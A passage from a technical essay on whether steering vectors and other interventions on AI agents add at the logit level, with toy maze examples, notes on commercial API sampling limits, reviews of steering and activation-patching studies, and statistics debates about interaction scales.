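If the mouse never takes the cheese in some condition, its estimated log-odds there are minus infinity, which is not a usable estimate. Language models often make the same choice every time. For 65 of the 72 Row prompts with k = 4 or k = 8, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies after reasoning. In the task with stated probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each gave 3,840 reasoned replies to prompts with unequal probabilities, and neither ever chose the less likely letter.

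A common correction adds half a visit to each count. For zero cheese visits out of 500, this gives log(0.5/500.5), or −6.9. Zero out of 50 gives −4.6, so the estimate depends heavily on the sample size. Many statistical packages offer logistic regression with Firth's penalty for this purpose. It gives the same values in a two-by-two design with a separate parameter for each condition.

The correction can itself create a spurious interaction. Suppose the mouse starts at −12 and each intervention adds 5, so that the log-odds are −12, −7, −7 and −2 and the true contrast is zero. With 500 visits per condition, the most likely result is no cheese visits in the first three conditions and about 60 in the fourth. The corrected log-odds are then −6.9, −6.9, −6.9 and −2.0, which give a contrast of +4.9 with an approximate standard error of 2.5, just reaching conventional significance.

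Zero in 500 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability up to about 0.6%, or log-odds up to −5.1, and it sets no lower limit on the log-odds. In this example, the baseline and both single interventions could each have log-odds far below −5.1. Because they enter the interaction contrast with different signs, the counts are compatible with a large positive interaction, a large negative one, or none.

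Dropping the conditions or prompts that contain zeros is no better, because it removes the cases where the agent's preference was strongest. If the agent always makes the same choice on a prompt, those choices provide little information about the effect on the logits, and they are not evidence that the effect is zero.

### What commercial models reveal

Reading the logits directly avoids the sampling problem, and anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. Commercial interfaces give less access. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its main programming interface, lists a temperature setting between 0 and 2 and an option to return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Log-probabilities are enough to compare two actions, because the normaliser cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If an action isn't among the 20, the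 experimenter learns only an upper limit on its probability.

OpenAI's recent reasoning models often lack these options. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the settings for temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra accepts no custom temperature or top-p value and returns no log-probabilities.

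Anthropic's reference for its Ruby library marks top-p and top-k as deprecated. Models released after Claude Opus 4.6 don't support them, and the reference lists no option for log-probabilities. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted a non-default temperature in November 2026. But OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 as one of the settings that "are no longer supported and will be ignored". An experimenter who missed that note could request temperatures of 0.2 and 1, get the same behaviour both times, and conclude that temperature doesn't affect the model's choices.

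Resampling from the middle of a trace is also difficult with commercial models, because the three providers in Foster's study returned summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. For the most capable of these models, an experimenter can usually only sample complete replies. The experimenter can use these replies to measure how two interventions combine in the model's behaviour, but not to determine whether their effects add at the logits.

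### A protocol for a two-by-two test

The design is the same whether or not the experimenter has access to the logits. The experimenter chooses the two actions to compare and a varied set of situations in advance, then tests every situation in all four conditions.

If the logits are available:

1. Use a format in which the answer is a single token, without reasoning, and read the logits of both actions in each condition. If several tokens can express the same answer, record each one.
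2. Subtract one logit from the other and calculate the interaction contrast separately for each situation. Neither temperature nor sampling error affects the result.
3. Report the average contrast and its spread across situations. The average is safe here because it is an average of logit differences.
4. Sample some choices and check that their frequencies match the logits.
5. If the model normally reasons first, repeat the test on complete replies, and treat the answer logits as a measurement of the last step only.

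If only choices are available:

1. Ask for single-token answers, fix the temperature at a known value and switch truncation off. Where the provider allows none of this, present the result as a finding about behaviour.
2. Run a small pilot and look for situations where all four frequencies lie roughly between 10% and 90%. Use new samples for the main test, and limit the conclusion to situations of that kind.
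3. Count every action, including invalid replies, and record each step of a longer task with the state in which the agent took it.
4. Plan the sample size with the formula for the standard error. About 500 samples per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a logit interaction of 0.5 if all frequencies are near one half and T is 1.
5. Fit a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each situation, and multiply the estimated interaction by T.
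6. Publish the raw counts. If some are zero, repeat the analysis with a different correction, and call the interaction undetermined if the answer changes.

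## Do interventions on real agents add at the logits?

Most of the mouse examples assumed that each intervention shifts the logits by a fixed amount. In a real network, researchers usually intervene on the activations partway through, and the later layers determine how the change affects the logits. The effects of separate interventions are guaranteed to add at the logits only if every later step is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to measure whether they add.

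### Where the effects must add

The last step of most networks is a matrix, W, which converts the final activations, h, into logits. It is the only step between a context's vector and the logits in the simplified language model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed. If an experimenter adds two vectors, v1 and v2, just before this step, the logits become

W(h + v1 + v2) = Wh + Wv1 + Wv2.

v1 adds Wv1 to the logits whether or not v2 is present, so the interaction contrast is exactly zero for every logit, however strong the vectors are.

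This remains true if the vectors overlap, meaning that they point partly in the same direction. Suppose the mouse's last layer reads two activations, x and y, and computes

cheese logit = x + y, corner logit = 2y.

With x = −1 and y = 2, the logits are 1 and 4, as in the first example. Adding the vector (2, 0) raises the cheese logit by 2 and doesn't change the corner logit. Adding (1, −1) lowers the corner logit by 2 and doesn't change the cheese logit. These vectors are only 45 degrees apart, but they reproduce the first example exactly.

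Perpendicular vectors, on the other hand, can affect the same logit. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both raise the cheese logit by 2. The angle between two vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether they affect the same choices, because that also depends on W.

### What later layers can do

Researchers add most steering vectors well before the logits. The activations then pass through nonlinear operations such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit that feeds the mouse's cheese logit has a value of −3, and each of two vectors adds 2 to it. Its values in the four conditions are −3, −1, −1 and +1, which the ReLU turns into 0, 0, 0 and 1. The contrast in the cheese logit is +1. This interaction is in the logits, so converting choice frequencies to log-odds won't remove it.

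Language models also contain attention layers, which multiply activations together. If two activations both equal 1, their product is 1. Doubling either activation raises the product to 2, and doubling both raises it to 4, so the contrast in the product is again +1.

A network is piecewise linear if it contains only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations. If the same units are active in all four conditions, and max-pooling selects the same activations, the effects on the logits add exactly. Larger vectors are more likely to switch a unit on or off, so effects that add at low strength may not add at high strength.

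### Normalisation acts like a temperature

Most language models also normalise their final activations before the last matrix. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to the vector's length, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The division scales all the logits by the same factor, as temperature does. Unlike the temperature, which the experimenter sets, this factor depends on the input and can change with every intervention.

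Suppose the mouse's final vector has length 5 and a component of −3 in a "cheese direction". Let the mouse's log-odds of cheese be 5 times that component divided by the length, which gives −3. Adding a second vector that raises the component by 6 brings it to +3 and leaves the length at 5, so the log-odds rise to +3.

A second vector is at right angles to the cheese direction and to the original activations. It has nothing to do with cheese or corners, but it doubles the length to 10. The log-odds are −1.5 with this vector alone and +1.5 with both. The contrast is 1.5 − 3 + 1.5 − 3, or −3, so the unrelated vector appears to halve the effect of the cheese vector. Doubling the sampler's noise produced the same kind of false interaction earlier, but this one appears in the logits, so fixing the sampler's temperature doesn't prevent it.

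An experimenter who can read the activations can correct for this by multiplying each condition's logit difference by the length of its vector before normalisation. In the example, this gives −15, +15, −15 and +15, and the contrast is zero. Any interaction that remains after this correction must come from earlier layers. (Some normalisation methods also add learned constants, whose contribution the experimenter has to subtract first.)

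At extreme strengths, normalisation rules out additivity altogether. In a standard language model, *skip connections* carry activations past each layer unchanged, so a vector v that the experimenter adds at one layer with strength α is still present at the end. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the resulting logits as

W × normalise(h + αv + R(α)),

where R(α) contains the rest of what the later layers contribute. Because those layers normalise their own inputs, R(α) stays bounded as α grows, and αv eventually outweighs everything else. The logits converge to W × normalise(v) for large positive strengths and to W × normalise(−v) for large negative ones (Proposition 4.1). In this limit they no longer depend on the prompt.

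Suppose a prompt change adds 2 to the log-odds on its own. Under very strong steering it adds almost nothing, so the interaction contrast in a two-by-two design approaches −2. For any prompt change that has an effect of its own, the contrast approaches the negative of that effect, because strong enough steering removes it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found signs of this limit in real models. They measured how well steered models predicted a million tokens of web text. The prediction error rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths, as expected if the model's output no longer depends on its input.

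They also checked which tokens became most likely under very strong steering. In their simplified model, these are the tokens whose logits grow fastest with steering. This held in real models when they steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers. A formula that works for a linear output layer can therefore fail when the steering vector passes through other layers first.

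### The maze-solving agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried combining steering vectors on the maze-solving agent that inspired the mouse. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the 5×5 region at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. When it didn't, it often headed for the corner, and sometimes it reached neither.

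The team made two vectors from activations about halfway through the network, where there are 32,768 of them:

- For the *cheese vector*, they placed the mouse at its starting square and recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze. The vector is the first set minus the second.
- For the *top-right vector*, they edited the maze to open a path to the extreme top-right square. The vector is the activations for the edited maze minus those for the original.

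They then subtracted the cheese vector or added the top-right vector at every square the mouse could occupy. They measured the effects in 100 mazes at the *decision square*, where the two routes diverge. Subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of heading for the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner.

Turner based the claim of "roughly additive effects" on maze diagrams showing what happened when he applied both vectors at once. Each square has an arrow whose horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and whose vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. Mini and colleagues show similar diagrams, in which the mouse ignores the cheese and is drawn to the corner. They say the diagrams demonstrate both effects at once, but claim only that the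 vectors "sometimes" avoid interfering destructively. Neither publication reports an interaction contrast for logits or probabilities.

If the two effects added at the logits, they would look far from additive in the arrows at a typical decision square. Suppose the choice there is between cheese and corner, with a 0.81 probability of cheese. Reducing this to 0.03 means lowering the log-odds by 4.9. If the top-right vector lowers them by 2, it would reduce the probability to 0.37 on its own. With both, additive logits would give a probability of 0.004. Adding the two changes in probability would instead predict −0.41, so the contrast in probability would be +0.42. Effects that added in the arrows at such a square would be evidence against additive logits.

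The diagrams could still look additive if the two vectors mattered at different squares. In one of Turner's mazes, the top-right vector mostly changes the arrows in the upper right quadrant. If the cheese vector mostly changes those around the route to the cheese, the combined diagram will show both changes side by side. It would be useful to learn that neither vector disrupts the other's effects elsewhere in the maze, but we still wouldn't know how the vectors combine when they influence the same choice.

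A proper test would take little compute. The network's weights are available, and a single run gives its output at any square, so an experimenter could read the logits in all four conditions at many decision squares without sampling any choices. Turner describes the output as 15 logits, but the mouse has only five actions (four directions and doing nothing), so some actions must combine several logits. The log-odds of those actions, like those of any group of actions, could show an interaction even if the logits didn't, so the experimenter would have to work with the individual logits.

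### Why the vectors don't work in reverse

Mini and colleagues also found that adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese, and that subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it less likely to head for the corner. Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

If all the layers after the intervention were linear, adding and subtracting a vector would change the logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. If these asymmetries are in the logits, some later layer must be responding nonlinearly, and the effects of two vectors that pass through it may not add.

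The asymmetry could instead come from saturation in the softmax. In a corridor where the mouse already moves towards the corner almost every time, a vector could lower the log-odds by 2 and the arrow would hardly change. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit the cheese vector results well. The median probability was 0.81, so at least half of the 100 mazes had room for an increase of 19 percentage points or more. If adding the vector had raised the log-odds by as much as subtracting it lowered them, a probability of 0.81 would have risen to 0.998.

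Saturation inside the network may better explain why the cheese vector works in only one direction. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the strength of the cheese signal, and lowers the cheese logit when it is active. When cheese is visible, s is 1 and the unit is inactive. Subtracting the vector reduces s to 0 and activates the unit, but adding it raises s to 2 and leaves the unit inactive. This asymmetry would appear in the logits as well as the probabilities, so measuring the logits would distinguish this explanation from saturation in the softmax.

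The effect of the top-right vector also changes with its strength. In the maze for which Turner shows the widest range, multiplying the vector by 0.5 had minor effects, multiplying it by 1 drew the mouse strongly to the corner, and multiplying it by 20 made the mouse much more likely to go down or left. Because of this reversal, a test at one strength can't settle whether the vectors add at others. The reversal doesn't prove that the logits responded nonlinearly, though, because with five actions a probability can rise and then fall even when every logit changes in proportion to strength.

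Mini and colleagues also describe the network's representation of the cheese as redundant, because 11 of the 128 channels at the same layer track its location. They could often attract the mouse to a chosen square by raising the activation for that square in one or more of these channels. They scored the edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead to the square. In 13×13 mazes, an edit of +5.5 to one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and an edit of +1 to all 11 gave 0.695. Because the edits differed in size and the score can't exceed 1, the small gain doesn't show whether the channels' effects add at the logits or duplicate each other.

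### Steering a model that has seen examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, predict that the effects of a steering vector and a series of examples in the prompt will add on the log-odds scale.

They used five sets of 1,000 questions that ask a language model whether it would say a given statement. Each set belongs to a persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. Before the final question, the prompt contained N questions with the persona's answers. The researchers also added a steering vector for the persona, multiplied by a strength m, and measured the probability that the model's answer would match the persona's.

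Their theory treats this probability as the model's degree of belief in the persona. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a belief are the prior log-odds plus the evidence, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In the theory, steering changes the prior and the examples supply the evidence. The log-odds are then

a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α),

and the sigmoid turns them into a probability. The constant b is the starting point, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ scales the effect of the examples. The exponent α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

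Suppose a and γ are 1, b is −4 and α is 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log-odds. Without steering, the persona's answer becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. With one unit of steering it takes 9, and with one unit in the opposite direction it takes 25.

With the same constants, the effects of two units of steering and nine examples add exactly in log-odds, but their contrast in probability is +0.36. Bigelow and colleagues write that steering and examples "interact to create a phase boundary", where behaviour changes suddenly. Their equation has no interaction term, so this is a mechanical interaction in the sense used for the mouse.

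They fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona. To test the equation, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the results for those strengths from the rest. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual values. The crossover is the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not.

| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossovers |
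|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect, so the equation couldn't be meaningfully tested there.

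For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted pattern held for strengths from −3 to 3 with the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and from −1.5 to 1.5 with the other two. At larger strengths, the share of answers that matched the persona moved towards 50%, even after many examples, as one would expect if the logits were approaching the prompt-independent limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived. A 50% match doesn't imply that the model was undecided on each question, because the persona's answer is "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the rest, so a model that always said "Yes" would also match half the time.

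### Does a good fit show that the effects add?

A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for an equation with four constants, but Bigelow and colleagues did not compare that equation with one that includes an interaction. The comparison matters because quite different equations can predict very similar probabilities.

For example, suppose the examples in the prompt set the log-odds at −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the steering strength is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. In one model, a unit of steering always adds 1 to the log-odds. In another, it adds only 0.5 when the examples set the log-odds at −4, and its effect grows steadily to 1.5 when they set them at 4. This is a large interaction, since the effect of steering triples. Yet the correlation between the two models' 25 probabilities is 0.99, because many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 in both models, where even a large difference in log-odds changes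 the probability very little.

The crossovers are more informative because they fall where the sigmoid is steepest. If the effects add, N^(1−α) at the crossover changes linearly with steering strength. An interaction between steering and evidence would bend the line, but the correlation could still be high if the bend were slight.

The researchers also averaged the probabilities over 100 prompts for each combination of strength and number of examples before fitting the equation. As with the mouse's two mazes, effects that add on every prompt can appear to interact after averaging. Averaging can also hide a true interaction.

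Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model, so they could calculate the interaction contrast in the log-odds for each prompt without sampling answers. They could also add a term proportional to m × N^(1−α) to the equation and test whether it improved predictions for the strengths they left out.

Their results are good evidence that an additive equation describes average behaviour well over a moderate range of steering strengths. Additivity was not guaranteed, because they steered at middle layers, such as layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, and many nonlinear layers follow. Their theory's additivity follows from the assumption that the log-odds of a belief depend linearly on the activations where the steering vector is added. The fit makes that assumption plausible as an approximation, but a moderate interaction could still be present.

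### Adding up the parts of a network

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the sum of separate effects with a joint effect inside Llama 2. They asked the model to complete a factual statement with one word, but told it not to use a particular word. They kept only facts for which forbidding the correct answer, rather than a wrong one, reduced the odds of the correct answer by a factor of at least 100. The average factor for these facts was more than 1,000.

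In the 7-billion-parameter version, the final activations are the sum of 1,057 vectors: one from the input embedding, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from the layers between them. To measure a component's effect, the researchers ran the model with a harmless word forbidden. They then replaced that component's vector with the one it produced when the correct answer was forbidden, kept all the other vectors unchanged, and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct answer against all other words.

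Replacing the 35 most influential components together was enough to suppress the correct answer as strongly as forbidding it. The larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, needed 36 and 34 components.

Wang and colleagues then added up the components' separate effects and compared the total with the effect of replacing the components together. The joint effect was larger, but the difference was small when they replaced only a few components, and smaller in the larger models.

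This doesn't mean that the components influenced one another. The researchers held every other vector fixed, so the components' contributions to the final activations added exactly. The extra effect can only have come from the later steps: the final normalisation, and the conversion of many logits into the log-odds of one answer against the rest. (They also counted upper- and lower-case versions of an answer together, which makes the answer itself a group.)

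Comparing one answer with all the others combined can produce such an effect on its own. Suppose the alternatives to cheese are the corner, with a logit of 0, and staying, with a logit of 3. Two interventions each add 2 to the corner logit, and together they add 4. Either one alone lowers the log-odds of cheese against everything else by 0.26, because staying is still the main alternative. Both together lower the log-odds by 1.26, more than twice the sum of the separate effects, because the corner becomes the main alternative.

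The researchers could separate the two sources of the discrepancy, normalisation and the comparison with all other answers, by correcting for the length of the final vector and comparing the correct answer with one specific alternative. If both answers were single tokens, the corrected effects would have to add exactly. The size of each correction would then show how much of the discrepancy came from each source.

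### Cancellation and dominance

Researchers who combine steering vectors often want to know whether each still has its intended effect. A vector can lose its intended effect on the agent's choices even when the vectors' effects on the logits add perfectly, though researchers may describe this as interference.

Two vectors can cancel when applied together. Suppose the mouse starts at even odds between the cheese and the corner. A cheese vector raises the cheese logit by 2 and lowers the corner logit by 1, and a corner vector does the opposite. Each alone takes the mouse to its target 95% of the time. Together they return it to 50%, and a researcher who tested only the combination might conclude that neither vector worked. The log-odds of cheese over corner are 0 with neither vector, 3 with the cheese vector, −3 with the corner vector and 0 with both, so the interaction contrast is zero.

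A strong vector can also make a weaker one look ineffective. If the cheese vector adds 1 to the log-odds and the corner vector subtracts 6, the cheese vector alone raises visits to the cheese from 50% to 73%. When the corner vector is present, the cheese vector raises them only from 0.2% to 0.7%, although it still adds 1 to the log-odds.

Overlap between concepts makes cancellation and dominance more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2026) note that steering towards one concept can also affect others whose representations are entangled with it. If an experimenter also adds a vector for one of those other concepts, it may strengthen or offset the first vector's side effect. The experimenter can find out which by measuring each vector's separate effect on every relevant logit, including those it was not meant to change, and adding the results.

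Normalisation produces another form of dominance, which does appear as an interaction in the logits. The limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived also applies when two vectors are combined, because their sum is also a vector. Suppose both are added just before the final normalisation, are perpendicular, and are strong enough to outweigh the original activations. Adding the second then reduces the first one's contribution to the logits to 71% of what it was alone if the two have the same length, and to 32% if the second is three times as long. This happens even if the second vector is unrelated to the first one's concept. Multiplying the logit differences by the length of the activation vector removes this effect.

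Any effect that remains after these checks is a true interaction, in which one vector changes how later layers respond to the other. Detecting it requires measuring each vector alone as well as both together, because it can't be distinguished from cancellation or dominance by the combination's success rate alone.

Additivity would greatly reduce the number of measurements an experimenter needs. Turner imagined a set of vectors that combine cleanly, each of which a designer could add or subtract, strongly or weakly, or leave out. With five settings per vector, ten vectors would give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. If all the effects added, an experimenter could predict the logits for every combination in a given situation from 41 measurements, one at baseline and one for each vector at each of its four nonzero settings.

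Testing the vectors in pairs would not justify that prediction. Suppose a ReLU unit's input starts at −5 and each of three vectors adds 2 to it. One vector brings the input to −3 and two bring it to −1, so the unit outputs zero in both cases. All three bring it to +1, and only then does the unit affect the logits.

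## When should behaviour be analysed at the logit level?

A researcher who wants to know how influences combine inside an agent should usually analyse its logits. Predicting how often the agent will do something, or how much harm will follow, requires probabilities, because the harm comes from the agent's actions.

### Two correct reports about the same safeguards

Suppose the cheese's owner doesn't want the mouse to eat it. The mouse's log-odds of going to the cheese are −2. The owner can install two safeguards, and each lowers the log-odds by 2 whether or not the other is in place.

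| Condition | Log-odds of cheese | Visits to the cheese per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −2 | 1,192 |
| Either one alone | −4 | 180 |
| Both | −6 | 25 |

An engineer checking whether the safeguards interfere with each other should look at the log-odds. The safeguards don't interfere, because each changes the log-odds by the same amount with or without the other. The owner, deciding whether to buy a second safeguard, should look at the number of visits prevented. The first safeguard prevents 1,012 visits and the second only 155 more.

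Both reports are correct, but each would mislead the reader it wasn't meant for. An engineer who saw only the visits might look for a fault that makes one safeguard disable the other, and an owner who saw only the log-odds might pay as much for the second safeguard as for the first.

Suppose both safeguards are in place and a designer wants to simplify the maze. Removing either one adds 155 visits per 10,000, which may seem tolerable. Adding the two effects to the baseline predicts 335 visits with both removed, but the mouse would make 1,192. When an outcome is rare, effects that add in log-odds approximately multiply its probability. Here, removing one safeguard multiplies the visits by about 7, and removing both multiplies them by about 48. Tests of single changes can therefore badly understate the combined harm of several changes, even if the changes affect the logits independently.

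The owner can still use the logits, because the number of visits prevented in one maze doesn't reliably predict the number prevented in another. If the log-odds start at 0 in a second maze and the safeguards have the same effects on them, the mouse makes 5,000 visits per 10,000 with no safeguard, 1,192 with one and 180 with both. The second safeguard prevents 1,012 visits in this maze, compared with 155 in the first. A good way to forecast harm is often to estimate the effects on the logits, use them to predict the probability in each situation, and report the result in visits. The experimenter has to check that the logit effects carry over to new mazes.

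The harm may also depend on something other than the number of visits. Suppose the mouse has 100 independent chances a night in the first maze, and a single visit spoils the whole cheese. The owner loses the cheese on almost every night without safeguards, on 84% of nights with one and on 22% with both. Adding the second safeguard therefore prevents nearly four times as many losses as adding the first. An analysis of harm should use the probability of the harmful event, which here is at least one visit in a night.

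### Is probability the natural scale?

Statisticians disagree about which scale researchers should use by default. Mize (2019), in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, assumes that researchers want to know about an outcome in its "natural" metric, the one in which they measured it. For a yes-or-no outcome, Mize takes this to be probability. If 40% of men and 60% of women voted, the effect of gender in the natural metric is 20 percentage points. The same gap is an odds ratio of 2.25, or a difference of 0.81 in log-odds.

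Mize reviewed 53 articles on interactions of this kind in the *American Sociological Review* from 2004 to 2016. Fifty judged the interaction only by the coefficient of the product term, which doesn't test for an interaction in probability. Mize recommends predicting the probabilities from the fitted model and comparing the differences between them, which amounts to calculating the interaction contrast. In 2018 the journal's editors called the question settled and told authors not to draw conclusions about the significance of an interaction from that coefficient.

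Mize also points out that the coefficients of logistic models have a scaling problem. A variable can seem to have a weaker effect in one group merely because that group's choices are noisier, as they would be at a higher temperature. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing log-odds across groups of people, but it matters less for an artificial agent whose temperature the experimenter sets.

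The statistics tutorial *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* rejects the editors' rule. It fits a logistic model to about 563,000 of the San Francisco traffic stops, adjusting for the driver's age and the time of day. With a product term for race and sex, the model's predicted search rate is 10.4 percentage points higher for Black men than for other men and 4.4 points higher for Black women than for other women, so the interaction in probability is 6.0 points.

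The tutorial then drops the product term, which forces the effects of race and sex to add on the log-odds. The model still gives an interaction of 4.8 points, with a standard error of only 0.1. The tutorial argues that if two groups start from different probabilities, a model without a product term will always show an interaction in probability, given enough data. Passing such a test would mean very little. (The exact formula for the contrast allows an exception when the four conditions are centred on even odds, but these search rates are far below that.)

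Both sides are right about the quantity they have in mind. All 6 points should matter to someone concerned with how many people the police search, because each point is one more search per hundred stops. But the points are little evidence of whether officers give race more weight when the driver is a man, since a model that adds the effects of race and gender on the log-odds scale produces most of them.

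Grossmann's objection that such work takes the choice of scale for granted also applies to Mize. But people who favour log-odds make an assumption too. In Grossmann's example, the two treatments have no interaction on the log-odds scale if the success rate with both is 0.533. The corresponding rate is 0.525 in a probit model, which uses a very similar curve, and 0.4 if effects add on the logarithm of the probability. Sociologists rarely have strong grounds for choosing among these curves, because nobody knows the function that turns a person's inclinations into choices.

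We know that an artificial agent turns its logits into choice probabilities with a softmax, because its designer put the softmax there. This makes the case for analysing behaviour at the logit level stronger than it is in sociology, at least for a single choice between two actions in a single situation. The case is weaker when the data pool situations, group actions or cover long sequences of choices, because the recorded outcome is then no longer a simple softmax of two logits.

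### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

Loftus showed that a crossover interaction, in which an effect reverses direction, remains under every rescaling that preserves order. If the cheese intervention raises visits to the cheese from 20% to 40% on its own, but lowers them from 70% to 50% when the corner intervention is present, the interaction contrast is negative on every such scale.

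If neither intervention's effect reverses when the other is present, some rescaling will always make the four measurements additive. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese on 10% of visits with neither intervention, 20% with only the first, 30% with only the second, and 90% with both. An increasing function can assign these percentages the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose interaction contrast is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. Psychologists call an interaction that rescaling can eliminate *removable*.

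A removable interaction can still be real, because the function that removes it may be unrelated to how the agent chooses. In this example, the contrast in log-odds is +2.2, so if the mouse makes a single softmax choice between two actions, the interventions interact at the logits.

Loftus also shows that knowing which way the curve bends is sometimes enough to infer the sign of the contrast in log-odds from the contrast in probability. Above one half, equal steps in probability require increasingly large steps in log-odds. So if both interventions raise the probability and all four probabilities are above one half, a zero or positive contrast in probability implies a positive contrast in log-odds. If all four are instead below one half, a zero or negative contrast in probability implies a negative contrast in log-odds.

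Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline class, in which one intervention has no effect under one condition of the other. No increasing rescaling can remove this interaction, because the zero effect stays zero and the effect under the other condition stays nonzero. But the researcher has to establish that the effect is exactly zero, which a non-significant result doesn't do. A real effect is especially easy to miss near the limits of the probability scale, where a large change in the log-odds may barely change the choice probability.

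Few psychologists seemed to know about the distinction when Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed the field. They gave 100 people, mostly postgraduate students and professors, a questionnaire about three invented experiments, each with a conclusion about an underlying psychological process. Only four recognised in their written answers that one of the interactions was removable. None of the 14 popular undergraduate statistics textbooks the team checked mentioned the problem.

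The team also examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. They classified only 4 as nonremovable, 20 as removable and 42 as borderline, although they had to judge nearly half of the interactions from graphs because the articles gave too little statistical detail. The other 62 conclusions depended either on the scale or on an effect being exactly zero, though they may still be correct. None of the articles cited Loftus.

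An experimenter who doesn't know the scale can learn more by testing each intervention at three strengths. The table shows an invented set of results from Loftus, applied to the mouse.

| | Cheese intervention: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corner intervention: high** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Medium** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Low** | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

No effect reverses direction here, since the probabilities rise along every row and up every column. But no increasing rescaling can make them additive. Suppose one could, and let K1, K2 and K3 be the contributions of the corner intervention from low to high, and C1, C2 and C3 those of the cheese intervention. Because 0.70 is greater than 0.65, and 0.45 is greater than 0.35,

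K3 + C2 > K2 + C3, and K2 + C1 > K1 + C2.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling K2 and C2 gives K3 + C1 > K1 + C3. The table contradicts this, because 0.50 is less than 0.55. Measurement theorists call the condition that fails here *double cancellation*. Sampling error makes such comparisons harder with real data, and psychologists are still developing statistical tests for removable interactions, for example in *The monotonic linear model* (2024).

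Researchers can also check the scale with a separate task. Birnbaum (1974) studied how people rate the likeableness of someone described by two adjectives. The adjectives interacted, but rescaling the ratings could have removed the interaction, so it might have come from how people used the rating scale. Birnbaum then had people rate the difference in likeableness between two adjectives. A simple subtraction model fitted these ratings, which supported the scale. People also compared pairs of described persons, and the order of their judgements was inconsistent with any additive model. Birnbaum concluded that the interactions were real.

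All these tests assume that a higher measured probability means a higher logit difference. This assumption can fail when there are more than two actions, in which case the experimenter should choose two and measure how often the agent takes the first when it takes either of them. This share depends only on the difference between their logits.

### The same choice in interpretability research

Researchers who study the internals of language models have debated the same question about *activation patching*. They run a model on one prompt, save some of its activations, insert them into a run on a different prompt, and measure the change in the output. If the inserted activations restore the first prompt's answer, they probably help produce it. Some researchers measured the change in that answer's probability, and others the change in the *logit difference* between it and a wrong answer.

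Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two metrics. One experiment tested the theory that when a model completes a factual prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the important processing happens at the last token of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda altered the subject in 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, then restored the original activations at different tokens. The table shows the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

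| How they altered the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token had a larger effect on probability than the middle tokens with both methods, as the theory predicts. Its effect on the logit difference was only slightly larger than theirs with the first method, and smaller with the second. The softmax may explain some of the difference between the two measures, because at low probabilities it exaggerates large logit changes relative to small ones, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

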